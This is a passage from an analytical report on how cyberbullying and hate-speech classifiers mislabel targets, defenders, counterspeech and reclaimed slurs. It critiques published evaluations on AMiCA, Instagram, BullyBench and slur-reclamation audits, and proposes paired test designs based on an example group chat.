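The calculation also affects the earlier 43%. With all the ordinary comments restored, targets would receive only 3% to 5% of the false accusations because ordinary comments are so numerous, but the false-aggressor rate for targets would still be 23%. A group's share of all errors is a poor basis for comparing classifiers because it changes with the mix of comments in the test. A rate for each group avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many comments the other groups wrote.

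Running the role classifier only on comments that a first filter has marked as bullying may not avoid the problem, because the filter can pass on many ordinary posts too. *Enhancing the Identification of Cyberbullying through Participant Roles* tests such a filter, also on AMiCA. It had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.82 on 5,380 bullying posts and 10,872 others. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 840 of the others, or 7.7%. At AMiCA's natural rate of bullying, its precision would also be about a third, so about two of every three posts it passed on would be ordinary. A role classifier with no label for ordinary posts would have to assign each of them a role in a nonexistent conflict.

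### A threshold that requires the answer

Sandoval and colleagues also report an F1 of 89.3% "with threshold". The threshold applies to the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its first choice. They set it at 0.7863 because a quarter of the model's correct victim labels had confidence below that level. The model's second choice replaces its first only when confidence is below the threshold and the first choice is wrong.

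That exception makes the figure unattainable in practice, because applying it requires knowing the true role, and a platform that knew the true role would not need the classifier. Under this rule, a replacement can correct a wrong label but never introduce an error, so the score cannot fall.

Without the exception, the rule would make things worse for targets. The model labelled about 886 victim comments correctly. The threshold was set so that a quarter of these, about 221, fall below it, and all of them would lose their correct label. The published recall for victims rises from 0.654 to 0.775 with the threshold, which means about 164 comments gain a correct label. Overall, 57 fewer victim comments would be labelled correctly, and recall would fall to about 0.61.

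The paper's "top-2" F1 of 95.7% has a related weakness, because it counts the model as right if the true role is either its first or its second choice. For victims, the score rises from 0.66 to 0.91, and Sandoval and colleagues think this is most likely because the model confuses victims with harassers. But if the model only narrows Carla's role in the football chat to "aggressor or target", the moderator still has to decide which she is.

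A usable rule would let the model abstain when its confidence is low. The developer would choose the confidence cut-off using data kept out of the final test, based on how much harm each kind of mistake does. They would then report how often the model abstains and how accurate the remaining labels are.

### Whether the test data stayed separate

A test score means little if the training data included something close to the test comments. Oversampling, which adds examples of rare classes so that a model doesn't ignore them, could have caused this here. Sandoval and colleagues used ADASYN, which creates artificial examples by blending the numerical representation of a real comment with those of similar ones. If a developer does this before splitting the data, a blend made partly from a test comment can end up in the training set.

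The paper's text doesn't specify whether the labels were balanced before or after the ten-fold split. Its diagram of the procedure, legible in Sandoval and colleagues' own copy, places "Label Balancing" under data processing, before the split. The number of comments in the results matches the original number for every bullying role, so the artificial examples were not scored, but this doesn't show whether they were in the training data. The model found none of the 24 assistants, which is evidence against a large leak, because with so few originals, blends made from test comments should have helped that class most.

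The question-and-answer pairs are a second possible leak. Each pair became two examples, one to classify the question with the answer as context and one to classify the answer with the question as context. The paper doesn't say whether both examples went into the same part of the split. If they didn't, the model could train on one and be tested on the other, and a question already labelled as a harasser's would be a strong hint about the answer's label. Neither leak is proven, but the 83.5% should count as an upper estimate until somebody repeats the test with whole conversations kept together and oversampling confined to the training parts.

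### Earlier classifiers on the same data

The first results on AMiCA look much weaker. Jacobs, Van Hee and Hoste (2020), in *Automatic classification of participant roles in cyberbullying*, reached a macro F1 of 55.84% for English, also with RoBERTa, and 56.73% for Dutch with a related model. Their figure is not comparable with 83.5%, which is a weighted average. It isn't quite comparable with the 61% macro average either, because, according to Sandoval and colleagues, Jacobs and colleagues counted assistants as harassers. Without the assistant row, Sandoval's macro average would be 77%.

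It is hard to tell how much of that lead is real, because removing some of the ordinary comments raised the later scores. At AMiCA's natural rate, the F1 for harassers would drop from 0.81 to at most 0.47. However, Sandoval and colleagues rebuilt the earlier model and ran it on their own test set, where it scored a weighted F1 of 58.0%, so their version seems to be a real improvement under those conditions.

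*Enhancing the Identification of Cyberbullying through Participant Roles* reports a weighted F1 of 0.76 for its role classifier, on posts already known to involve bullying. The F1 by role was 0.83 for harassers, 0.70 for defenders, 0.60 for victims and zero for assistants. In most of the errors, the classifier labelled victims as harassers. The paper, too, attributes these errors to targets who swear back.

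Because this classifier chooses between the bullying and the defending side before it picks the exact role, its results show at which step those errors arise. When a post was already known to be on the defending side, the classifier separated the two roles well, with F1 scores of 0.95 for victims and 0.85 for defenders. It did worse at choosing the side, placing 33% of the posts by victims and defenders on the bullying side. It read each post alone, whereas Sandoval's later model also read the other half of the exchange. This may partly explain why Sandoval's model did better, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

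When Sandoval and colleagues added ordinary comments to the test of the older system, its F1 fell from 56.1% to 21.7%. Most of that drop was unavoidable because the system had no label for ordinary comments and so misclassified every one. A platform that deployed it without a very good filter to remove them first would have the same problem.

### The same problem on Instagram

The Loyola group later moved from AMiCA to Instagram. In *Cyberbullying Role Detection Using LLMs*, a conference-style poster, Sandoval Madrigal, Abuhamad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 103,371 comments labelled with seven roles. Aggressive victims have their own label, so the scheme directly measures how well a model recognises targets who retaliate.

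| True role | Comments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive bystander | 89,533 | 95.25% | 92.62% | 93.91% |
| Bully | 9,153 | 49.50% | 67.28% | 56.97% |
| Aggressive defender | 1,574 | 33.11% | 26.24% | 28.41% |
| Non-aggressive victim | 1,282 | 22.16% | 15.91% | 18.29% |
| Non-aggressive defender | 1,260 | 30.03% | 28.49% | 28.96% |
| Aggressive victim | 356 | 12.33% | 8.44% | 9.61% |
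| Bully assistant | 213 | 17.53% | 13.94% | 15.26% |

The model's overall F1 was 87.47%, higher than on AMiCA. Its overall accuracy was 87.18%, compared with 86.61% for a program that always answered "passive bystander". The model recognised only about one in twelve of the aggressive victims' comments, and half of its "bully" labels were wrong.

In a variant without passive bystanders, accuracy fell to 61.35%. Bullies wrote about 66% of the remaining comments, so a program that labelled everyone a bully would have been more accurate. Accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model, because that program would have labelled every target and defender as an aggressor.

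The poster doesn't break the errors down by predicted label, so we can't tell from it how many of the missed targets the model labelled as bullies. Some of the errors may be due to the dataset's labels. The figures above use a labelling called "Roles Ordered". The poster doesn't explain the name, but it sounds like the fixed order that Sikdar and colleagues used to break ties. Under the alternative, majority labels, the same comments contain 154 aggressive victims instead of 356. More than half of that class may therefore be comments on which the annotators never agreed, and even a perfect reader would have struggled to match their labels.

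### From messages to people

These rates are per comment, but platforms usually act against people. If a platform acts on a single "aggressor" label, a target's risk grows with every reply. At 23.12% per comment, a target who writes three replies has a 55% chance of being labelled an aggressor at least once, and one who writes five has a 73% chance. These figures assume the mistakes are independent, but they would cluster on targets who swear, so the risk would be lower for a polite target and higher for one like Carla.

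Combining a person's messages into one score doesn't necessarily help. The method of Ollagnier and colleagues averages two fractions for each participant: their hateful messages as a share of all messages in the chat, and as a share of their own messages. It labels the highest scorer the bully and the lowest scorer the victim. The idea is that bullies attack repeatedly while targets only react.

Suppose again that the first step flags messages 3, 5, 6 and 7 of the football chat.

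| Person | Flagged messages | Share of all 8 messages | Share of own messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 2 of 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Carla | 1 of 2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Dean | 1 of 3 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Milo | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rosa, who defended Carla, is labelled the bully, and Milo, who laughed at Carla, is labelled the victim. Dean scores lower than Carla because two of his three messages contain no abusive words, and one of those is his complaint about being abused. The second fraction, which is meant to capture an intention to harm, makes the result worse for Rosa because it lowers the score of anyone who mixes attacks with harmless remarks. An audit therefore has to count wrongful blame both per message and per person, using the platform's own rule for combining message results into a result for each person.

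### Newer models

BERT and RoBERTa are far weaker than the models of December 2026, which can process a whole group chat at once. *BullyBench* (Verma, Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025) went part of the way towards testing such models by comparing fine-tuned RoBERTa and GPT-2 with Llama-3.3-70B, which received instructions and at most a few examples instead of further training. One of the paper's classifiers also abstains when no role reaches a set probability, a rule that a platform could use.

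Twelve Irish teenagers aged 15 and 16 helped write the BullyBench test messages, working from bullying scenarios. Defenders account for 44% of the messages, bullies for 18% and victims for under 5%. The large share of defender messages makes BullyBench useful for studying wrongful blame of defenders like Rosa, but it has too few victim messages to give a precise false-aggressor rate for targets. It also contains no ordinary conversations, so precision measured on it would not carry over to a live platform.

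There appear to be no published per-role results for the current leading models. These models may well do better than 23%, particularly when they can see how a fight began, but a developer who wants to rely on that has to measure it. Good results on the role-play chats that Kazemi and colleagues analysed would be weak evidence, because the participants playing victims were almost never rude.

The test also needs enough messages from targets. If the true rate is near 23%, the margin of error is about plus or minus eight percentage points with 100 target messages and less than three with 1,000. Comparing groups requires even more messages. With 100 target messages from each of two groups, even a ten-point gap between their false-aggressor rates could be due to chance.

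## Testing defensive replies and counterspeech

The classifier that Sandoval and colleagues trained on AMiCA labelled 23% of targets' comments as coming from harassers. The football chat shows why replies to abuse are easy to mistake for attacks. Rosa's message 7 repeats Dean's phrase "pathetic waste of space", Carla's message 5 is an insult, and a model whose input starts at message 5 lacks what Dean wrote to her before that. A model can get better at handling quotations and still blame Carla, so a developer should test for each problem separately.

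### Using a phrase and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. Dean uses "pathetic waste of space" to insult Carla, while Rosa mentions the phrase to object to it. Her message is counterspeech, a reply that challenges an abusive message. A classifier that relies on the phrase alone will treat Dean and Rosa the same way.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often models make this mistake. They took pairs of texts from existing datasets, each made up of a hateful or false statement and a reply that rebuts it. On average, the two texts in a pair shared a run of about 3.4 words. The models saw each text alone and had two tasks: to decide whether it used or merely mentioned the harmful language, and to decide whether it was itself hate speech or misinformation.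 These are the hate speech results for four of the systems:

| System | Counterspeech mistaken for use | Counterspeech labelled hate speech | Real hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Perspective API (Google's toxicity scorer) | Not tested | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| ToxiGen HateBERT (a hate speech classifier) | Not tested | 24.4% | 77.8% |

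Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of replies in which it had mistaken a mention for use, but only 4.5% of those in which it had recognised the mention. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that mistaking mentions for use leads to wrongful flagging. That is plausible, although a confusing text could also cause both mistakes.

GPT-4 flagged anti-hate replies more often when they contained quotation marks (28.6% against 7.2%). The first percentage apparently comes from only seven replies, but the misinformation results show the same pattern (25.0% against 9.8%). This may be because people quote word for word mainly when the original was especially nasty. Rosa's careful quotation of Dean could therefore make her message more likely to be flagged.

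Gligorić and colleagues reduced GPT-4's errors on counterspeech by changing the prompt. They explained the distinction between using hateful language and mentioning it, told the model that a mention does not make a text hateful, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step. The share of counterspeech it labelled as hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. Examples alone reduced the share of mislabelled counterspeech to 5.0%.

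These results are mostly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old. Later tests show that the problem persisted after GPT-4, but they don't give a comparable error rate. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and sorted a sample of their false alarms by hand. Counterspeech made up between 6% and 9% of each service's false alarms. That figure doesn't show how often a service flags counterspeech, and the targets' share of false accusations on AMiCA has the same limitation.

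In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller open models to apply one moderation rule at a time. The rule on offensive wording allowed mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe, repeated or dominant. On the two datasets with an error breakdown, all four models erred mainly by flagging texts that should have passed.

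Another rule concerned the author's harmful intent, which the newer models often missed. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 detected 33% of the texts with harmful intent and Gemini detected 25%. Both were still more than 90% accurate because few of the comments had such intent. On a dataset from OpenAI, they detected 90% and 80%, respectively.

A role-assigning classifier with both weaknesses would tend to blame Rosa for repeating an abusive phrase and miss Dean's attacks when he makes them without abusive words. However, the "correct" labels in this test came from GPT-4.1's scores. Zhang and colleagues checked those labels on 200 texts against the majority view of five people, and they matched on 82% for wording and 84% for intent. The models also classified single texts, so the test does not show how they would classify roles in a whole thread.

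Matched pairs offer a cleaner test of the use–mention distinction. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 72 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of English and Hindi in Latin letters. Both sentences in a pair contain the same slur, but one condemns it. A pair counts as correct only if a model labels both sentences correctly. The best of five simple classifiers did so for 82% of the pairs. A leading language model got every pair right, but it had helped write the test, so its score is best read as an upper bound.

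The pairs also show how hard it is to write such a test. In the main example, the sentence that is supposed to use the slur translates as "She was called [slur]", which a target reporting abuse could also write. The language model itself marked two of the sentence patterns as borderline because they report a slur without condemning it. A developer who copies this method should have other people check which sentences are attacks.

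### Defenders who really are hostile

A model that handled quotations perfectly would still classify some replies as hostile. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) studied the replies that newcomers to 104 Reddit hate forums received when their first comment contained hate speech. They used a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to identify the counterspeech and the Perspective API to score its toxicity.

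Counterspeech was less toxic on average than hate speech, but about 88% more toxic than replies in the same forums that were neither. Because quoted abuse could have inflated the score, Hickey and colleagues removed the quotations, replaced common slurs with neutral terms and scored the replies again. The averages hardly changed, so most of the extra toxicity was in the defenders' own words.

The 88% is still approximate because, at the setting used, about one in five comments the model labeled as counterspeech was something else. Any hate speech among them would have raised the average. An average also doesn't show how many defenders were hostile, and people who argue in hate forums may be ruder than people who defend a teammate. Even so, the finding fits Sikdar and colleagues' Instagram data, in which 72% of bullying sessions had at least one aggressive defender.

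A model can correctly give a hostile defender's reply a high toxicity score but mislabel the defender's role. Lowering the toxicity score of every reply to protect people like Carla would make the scores less accurate, and the model might still label Carla the aggressor.

Test data can easily leave these people out. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) reviewed 90 papers in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* and found that counterspeech usually means non-aggressive speech, although some classification schemes include hostile language as a strategy. They also note that its writers may be targets themselves. Experts wrote the anti-hate replies that Gligorić and colleagues used, so a model could do well on those replies and still fail on Carla's.

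### What earlier messages change

People judge a reply quite differently when they can see the comment it answers. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) had one group of annotators label 6,846 Reddit comments with the preceding comment visible, and another group label the same comments without it.

| Label with the preceding comment | Hate speech without it | Counterspeech without it | Neutral without it |
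|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counterspeech | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

Annotators who did not see the context recognised only about a quarter of the comments that were counterspeech in context, and labelled nearly a fifth of them as hate speech. (The paper's text describes the percentages in the opposite direction, but only the table's rows add up to 100%.) In one example, a commenter calls the women they meet at work stupid and hate-filled, and someone replies, with a crude insult, that the commenter may be the problem. Without the first comment, the reply looks like hate speech. Some of the changes in labels will be ordinary disagreement, because different people annotated the comments with and without context.

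Models gained much less from context. When Yu and colleagues gave RoBERTa the preceding comment as well, its F1 for counterspeech rose from 0.38 to 0.44. With extra training data it reached 0.53, but it still missed about half of the counterspeech. *Context Matters* (2025) reports that four classifiers improved substantially when they were given the tweet that a possibly abusive reply was answering. Including the earlier message helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well.

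*Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) found a similar gap when it compared ChatGPT with human annotators on 39 threads from banned Reddit forums. It separated "inappropriate" language, such as swearing and slurs, from "targeting", which means attacking a person or group. In one test where GPT-4 could read the earlier comments in the thread, it agreed with experts that a comment was inappropriate in 16 of 17 cases, but that it was targeting someone in only 8 of 17. A confusing answer format may explain part of the difference.

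They also compared when targeting begins. By the crowd workers' labels, it began before the first inappropriate comment in 43.6% of the threads and after it in 2.6%. By ChatGPT's labels, the figures were 13% and 49%. This suggests that ChatGPT tended to detect an attack only after the language had turned rude. Such a model could miss Dean's clean but harsh message 1. If Dean had never become abusive, the model might have dated the start of the conflict to Carla's insult.

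ChatGPT's timing figures are inconsistent. In one table, its first targeting label fell in the opening third of 38% of the threads, but in another, it found targeting in the opening third of 97% of them. The two numbers should be equal, as they are for the crowd workers (46% in both tables), so the timing comparison is only a reason to test further.

The effect of changing the model is better documented. With the same prompt, switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4o raised the number of missed items from 16 to 41, out of 136 that experts had marked as targeting, and lowered the number of false accusations from 27 to 16. A developer therefore has to repeat the tests after every model upgrade, even if nothing else has changed.

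### A test for replies

None of these studies swaps the order of the speakers to see whether the blame moves with it. A developer can do this cheaply as part of a wider test. The starting point is a set of replies whose authors' roles people agree on after reading the whole conversation. The tester then shows the model each reply in several versions. For Carla's message 5, "Shut your mouth, Dean, you nasty little idiot", they could look like this:

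| Version | What the model sees | Label for Carla that the input supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Message 5 | Unclear |
| After the attack | Message 3 (Dean's abuse), then 5 | Target |
| After a harmless message | Dean: "Training is at seven on Tuesday", then 5 | Aggressor |
| Order swapped | Message 5, then 3 | Aggressor, at least in her opening message |

The harmless version is a control, because without it a model could pass by labelling every reply as self-defence. If the model has no "unclear" label, the first version still shows how often it assigns "aggressor" with too little information.

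"Shut your mouth" implies that Dean has already been talking, so before swapping the messages, the tester should shorten this one to "Dean, you nasty little idiot" and use the short form in both orders. People need to label the swapped version afresh. Even when Dean's message comes second, telling someone that nobody wants them and that they should quit goes well beyond answering an insult. The names should stay the same, since changing them would also test the effect of gender.

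The next step is to vary how many earlier messages the model receives:

| Earlier messages shown | What the earliest one adds | Label for Carla that the input supports |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Unclear |
| 1 (message 4) | Milo laughs and repeats "waste of space" | Unclear |
| 2 (messages 3 and 4) | Dean's abuse | Target |
| 3 (messages 2 to 4) | Carla's explanation that she was ill | Target |
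| 4 (messages 1 to 4) | Dean's opening criticism | Target |

One earlier message isn't enough context here. On Reddit, a reply usually answers the comment directly before it, but in a group chat someone else may have posted in between. If the input includes only Milo's laughter before Carla's reply, she seems to attack someone who hasn't said anything. The tester should also extend the input to message 8, because Dean's complaint about being abused could change a label that was right at message 5.

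Language models tend to neglect the middle of a long text. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) divided the platform's chat into 50-line conversations to avoid this problem while preserving the turn-taking. But fixed blocks of any length can cut a fight in two, and a block that started at message 5 would contain only the misleading half of this one. Overlapping blocks reduce that risk. To find a model's practical limit, the tester can insert 10, 50 or 200 harmless messages from other people between the attack and the reply, and note when Carla's label changes. The timestamps should stay within a few minutes, because an insult sent the next day is a different case.

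The scoring should follow Yadav and Bhardwaj and give credit for a pair only when the model judges both versions correctly. Suppose a tester has 100 replies, each shown once after an attack and once after a harmless message. A model that always answers "target" has a false-aggressor rate of zero after the attacks, but it mislabels all 100 unprovoked insults. Its accuracy is 50% and its pair score is zero. The test report should give the pair score and both error rates from several runs. It should also include the hostility score, which should stay roughly the same within a pair because the reply's wording is the same.

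The tester should test Rosa's message 7 separately, using four versions. The first is the original, the second removes the quotation marks, and the third replaces the quoted insult, "pathetic waste of space", with "something cruel". In the fourth, Rosa calls Dean a "pathetic waste of space" herself. If the model also sees the earlier messages, it should label Rosa a defender in all four versions. Her hostility score should rise sharply only in the fourth, because she uses the insult herself.

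### When a reply becomes an attack

Retaliation can be worse than the attack that prompted it, so platforms have good reason to forbid it and not to give people who hit back the benefit of the doubt. TikTok's rules, as Gligorić and colleagues quoted them in 2023, prohibited answering harassment with "retaliatory harassment" but exempted "non-harassing counter speech". Under such a rule, a moderator might remove Carla's message 5, but that decision would be about her message and would not make her the aggressor in the conflict.

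Hostile replies can also prolong a fight. Hickey and colleagues found that more toxic replies to newcomers were more likely to draw toxic answers. Newcomers who received counterspeech were about two percentage points less likely to keep posting elsewhere in the forum, and excluding toxic counterspeech from the analysis did not change this effect. The estimate for toxic counterspeech alone was too uncertain to show an effect in either direction. A platform may therefore want to discourage hostile replies even when it agrees with the people who write them.

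The claim "they started it" may also be false, or may depend on where one starts reading. Carla and Dean, for example, could have fought in another channel the night before. Barbarestani and colleagues describe threads in which someone insults a person outside the conversation, another participant attacks the insulter, and the two then trade abuse. The first insult targets nobody in the conversation, so the person who objects to it is the first to attack a participant. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can use counterspeech to harass those they disagree with, and that protecting counterspeech may let harmful content through. If a model excused every reply, aggressors would learn to provoke someone quietly, wait for an outburst and then attack in supposed self-defense.

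Who spoke first is therefore evidence about the roles, but it can't settle them. A workable definition of a defensive reply is that it answers an attack the reviewer can see, is aimed at the person who made it, doesn't raise the stakes much, and stops when the attack stops. Carla's message 5 meets all of these conditions. She insults Dean once, straight after Dean has abused her. Small changes would turn her reply into a counter-attack:

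| Change to Carla's reply | Why it is no longer defence |
|---|---|
| She insults Dean's sister | The sister has done nothing to her |
| She posts Dean's home address | This exposes Dean to danger, which an insult does not |
| She repeats the insult every day for a week after Dean has apologised | There is no longer an attack to answer |

People will disagree about how far a reply may go, so annotators also need an "unclear" option here. When a reply is clearly a counter-attack, the message label should be "aggressor", but the episode label should still record that Dean attacked Carla first. Developers should add counter-attacks to the test, because a model that has simply learned never to label anyone under attack as an aggressor would pass every earlier version of message 5 but mislabel the one in which Carla posts the address.

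## Testing reclaimed slurs

Carla's message 5 is an insult, so a classifier that flags it has detected real hostility. Rosa's message 6, "Leave her alone. Us dykes look after our own", contains a slur but attacks nobody. A classifier that treats the slur as an attack will label Rosa the aggressor, and because the word refers to lesbians, it may label Carla her target. But the classifier can't ignore the slur either, since Dean could use the same word to hurt both women.

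### Two kinds of reclamation

The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two ways a group reclaims a slur. In *pride reclamation*, members use the word to express pride in belonging to the group and present it as an acceptable name for the group, as with "queer." In *insular reclamation*, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie, and it remains unacceptable as a general name for the group. Many Black speakers use the n-word this way. Message 6 has elements of both, because Rosa is declaring solidarity with Carla in front of the whole team.

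Insular uses are harder for a role-assigning classifier because they often address somebody. If Rosa greets Carla with "Morning, you old dyke", the message has a slur, the word "you" and a recipient, just as an insult would. A classifier that misreads it will label one friend an aggressor and the other a target. In a real conflict, the same mistake means labeling a defender as a second attacker. People outside the group rarely reclaim its slurs, so these mistakes mainly affect the people the slurs were meant to hurt.

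### How far community members agree

Members of the affected groups seem the obvious people to supply the correct answers a test needs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 of them to label 300 texts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word. They recruited the annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work in AI. Each annotator worked on one slur that their own community has reclaimed.

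For each text, the annotators recorded whether the slur was used in a derogatory way, whom it was aimed at, the context, and what kind of reclamation the text showed if its author belonged to the group. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would want this if the author did not.

Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does but can also be used with several annotators and missing answers. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last two rows below are calculated from their published label counts.

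| | B-word | F-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Alpha across all questions | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Alpha for "reclaimed or not" | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Alpha for "derogatory or not" | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Would report it if the author is outside the group | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Would report it if the author is in the group | 41% | 29% | 24% |

The paper reports the number of annotators inconsistently. One sentence about recruitment lists nine people for the f-word and six for the b-word. But each slur had 100 texts, and the table of labels has 900 entries per question for the b-word and 600 for each of the other two, so the nine must have worked on the b-word.

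Six Black annotators judging whether uses of the n-word were reclaimed agreed no more often than chance would predict. Even when the two kinds of reclamation were merged into one label, all the annotators agreed on only 11% to 13% of the texts. Some found it hard to imagine a reclaimed use of the text. Others lacked the background to interpret it, and one said of a few deadpan lines about women that "this could be nothing or hate speech".

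In the last two rows, the annotators judged the same words both times, and only the imagined author changed. For the n-word, this change cut the share who wanted the text reported by more than half. The effect was much smaller for the b-word, which people of all genders now use casually.

Annotators also labelled some uses both reclaimed and derogatory. For the n-word, they answered "derogatory" 276 times but chose "neither kind of reclamation" only 161 times, so they must have given both labels in at least 115 of the 600 judgements. Part of the overlap may come from the questions, since annotators were told to assume an in-group author only for the one about reclamation. But people do insult members of their own group, so a "reclaimed" label doesn't prove that a message was friendly.

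Chance and colleagues then measured the average gap between the Perspective API's score for attacks on identity and the share of annotators who would report the text. For the n-word, the gap was 0.14 when the author was an outsider and 0.42 when the author was Black. Perspective gave every text containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40, in effect scoring every author as an outsider.

### Newer systems on the same texts

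Chance and Chang (2026), two members of the same team, then tested possible replacements for Perspective, which Google is retiring. In *Policy Over Purpose*, they ran eight language-model systems on the 300 texts, with Perspective for comparison. Four were general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard).

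The general models labelled each slur "reclaimed" or "derogatory". Most of the moderation systems can't produce these labels, so Chance and Chang converted their outputs. For example, they counted a text as "derogatory" if LlamaGuard 3 classified it as unsafe. To set the correct answers, they merged pride and insular reclamation into "reclaimed", treated "neither" as "derogatory" and took the annotators' majority vote.

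Agreement with that vote, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the systems. It was highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word, where only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the texts. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only with a longer prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed text as harmful. The purpose-built systems did no better as a group than the general ones.

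The longer prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group. It raised the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but lowered those of Llama 3.1 and WildLlama, so developers can't assume that a prompt that helps one model will help another.

ShieldGemma takes a written policy instead of a question and returns the probability that a text violates it. Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but this overstates the improvement, judging by how the probabilities changed.

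| Average change in ShieldGemma's violation probability | Reclaimed texts | Derogatory texts |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| B-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A policy that helped the model tell the two uses apart would have lowered the first column and left the second unchanged. For the n-word, both columns fell by nearly the same amount, and for the b-word, the column for derogatory texts fell more. The overall averages must therefore look better because of the f-word or the different mix of slurs in the two columns. Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma became more lenient in general and would also miss more real abuse.

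This leniency raised the F1 score because most of the texts were reclaimed. A program that let every slur through by labelling all 300 texts "reclaimed" would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's improved score.

The models' written explanations were no better as evidence of understanding. With the longer prompt, the models repeated words from its definitions whichever label they had chosen. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in that prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. A fluent explanation may therefore only repeat the platform's own policy to the moderator reading it.

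### How much of this is the models' fault

The audit's correct answers come from annotators who barely agreed with each other. If agreement on the n-word is at chance level, a seventh Black annotator would probably match the majority vote about as often as chance. A model's near-zero kappa on the n-word could therefore mean either that it doesn't understand reclamation or that it understands it as well as the annotators do. The ranking has the same problem, because the systems did best on the b-word, then the f-word, then the n-word, and the annotators' agreement about reclamation falls in the same order.

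A developer can check for this by comparing each annotator's labels with the majority label of the others and reporting the result next to the model's. Chance and Chang acknowledge that their labels are majority votes on a difficult task, but they don't report this human baseline.

Treating "neither" as "derogatory" adds further errors. One text uses the British word for cigarettes in a remark about smoking twenty of them, and some of the b-word texts are about actual dogs. An annotator who chose "neither" for these was right, but the audit would count a model as correct for calling them derogatory.

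The texts are also less natural than the term "social media posts" suggests. Only 146 came directly from Twitter. Another 141 came from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to trick a hate speech classifier, so there may be no real author whose identity could settle the question. Chance and colleagues also selected texts that another classifier had scored as either very toxic or not toxic at all. Error rates on such a sample wouldn't carry over to a live chat.

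WildGuard's makers built it to judge requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, but this test used isolated posts. It flagged every reclaimed text, which is a good reason not to use it as a filter for group chats but is little evidence of how well it does its intended job. Omni-Moderation's results also warrant caution because Chance and Chang describe it as returning probability scores, yet they also report written labels and explanations from it without making clear how they obtained them.

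The audit shows that a system's purpose doesn't reliably predict how it handles slurs, so a platform has to test the system it intends to use. The results don't show how well current leading models would do, because all eight systems are old by December 2026 standards and three of the four general models are small.

Some of the criticism still holds. Perspective's scores for the n-word don't depend on the disputed labels, and neither does the finding that LlamaGuard 3 classified nearly everything it flagged as "hate", regardless of the slur. Black users have reason to expect that systems like these will flag their ordinary conversation.

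Annotators chose "counter speech" as the main context in only 60 of 1,760 answers, so the corpus has very few people like Rosa. This gap matters especially for role labels. When the models had to pick the context from eight options, the best one scored 41%, although the annotators hardly agreed on the context either.

### Models that could see the author

The annotators in the audit knew to imagine an in-group author. The basic prompt did not give the models this information. The longer prompt included it but also added the definitions, so the audit can't separate the effect of identifying the author as in-group from the effect of providing definitions.

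Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, gave models clues to the identity of a post's author. The experiments, published in Nature Human Behaviour, compared models with 1,854 human participants. Larger, more advanced models made context-sensitive judgements that closely matched those of people. An earlier version, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, tested only GPT-4o and reports that the model recognised norms about who may use a reclaimed slur. The model did better with both visual and written clues to identity than with either alone.

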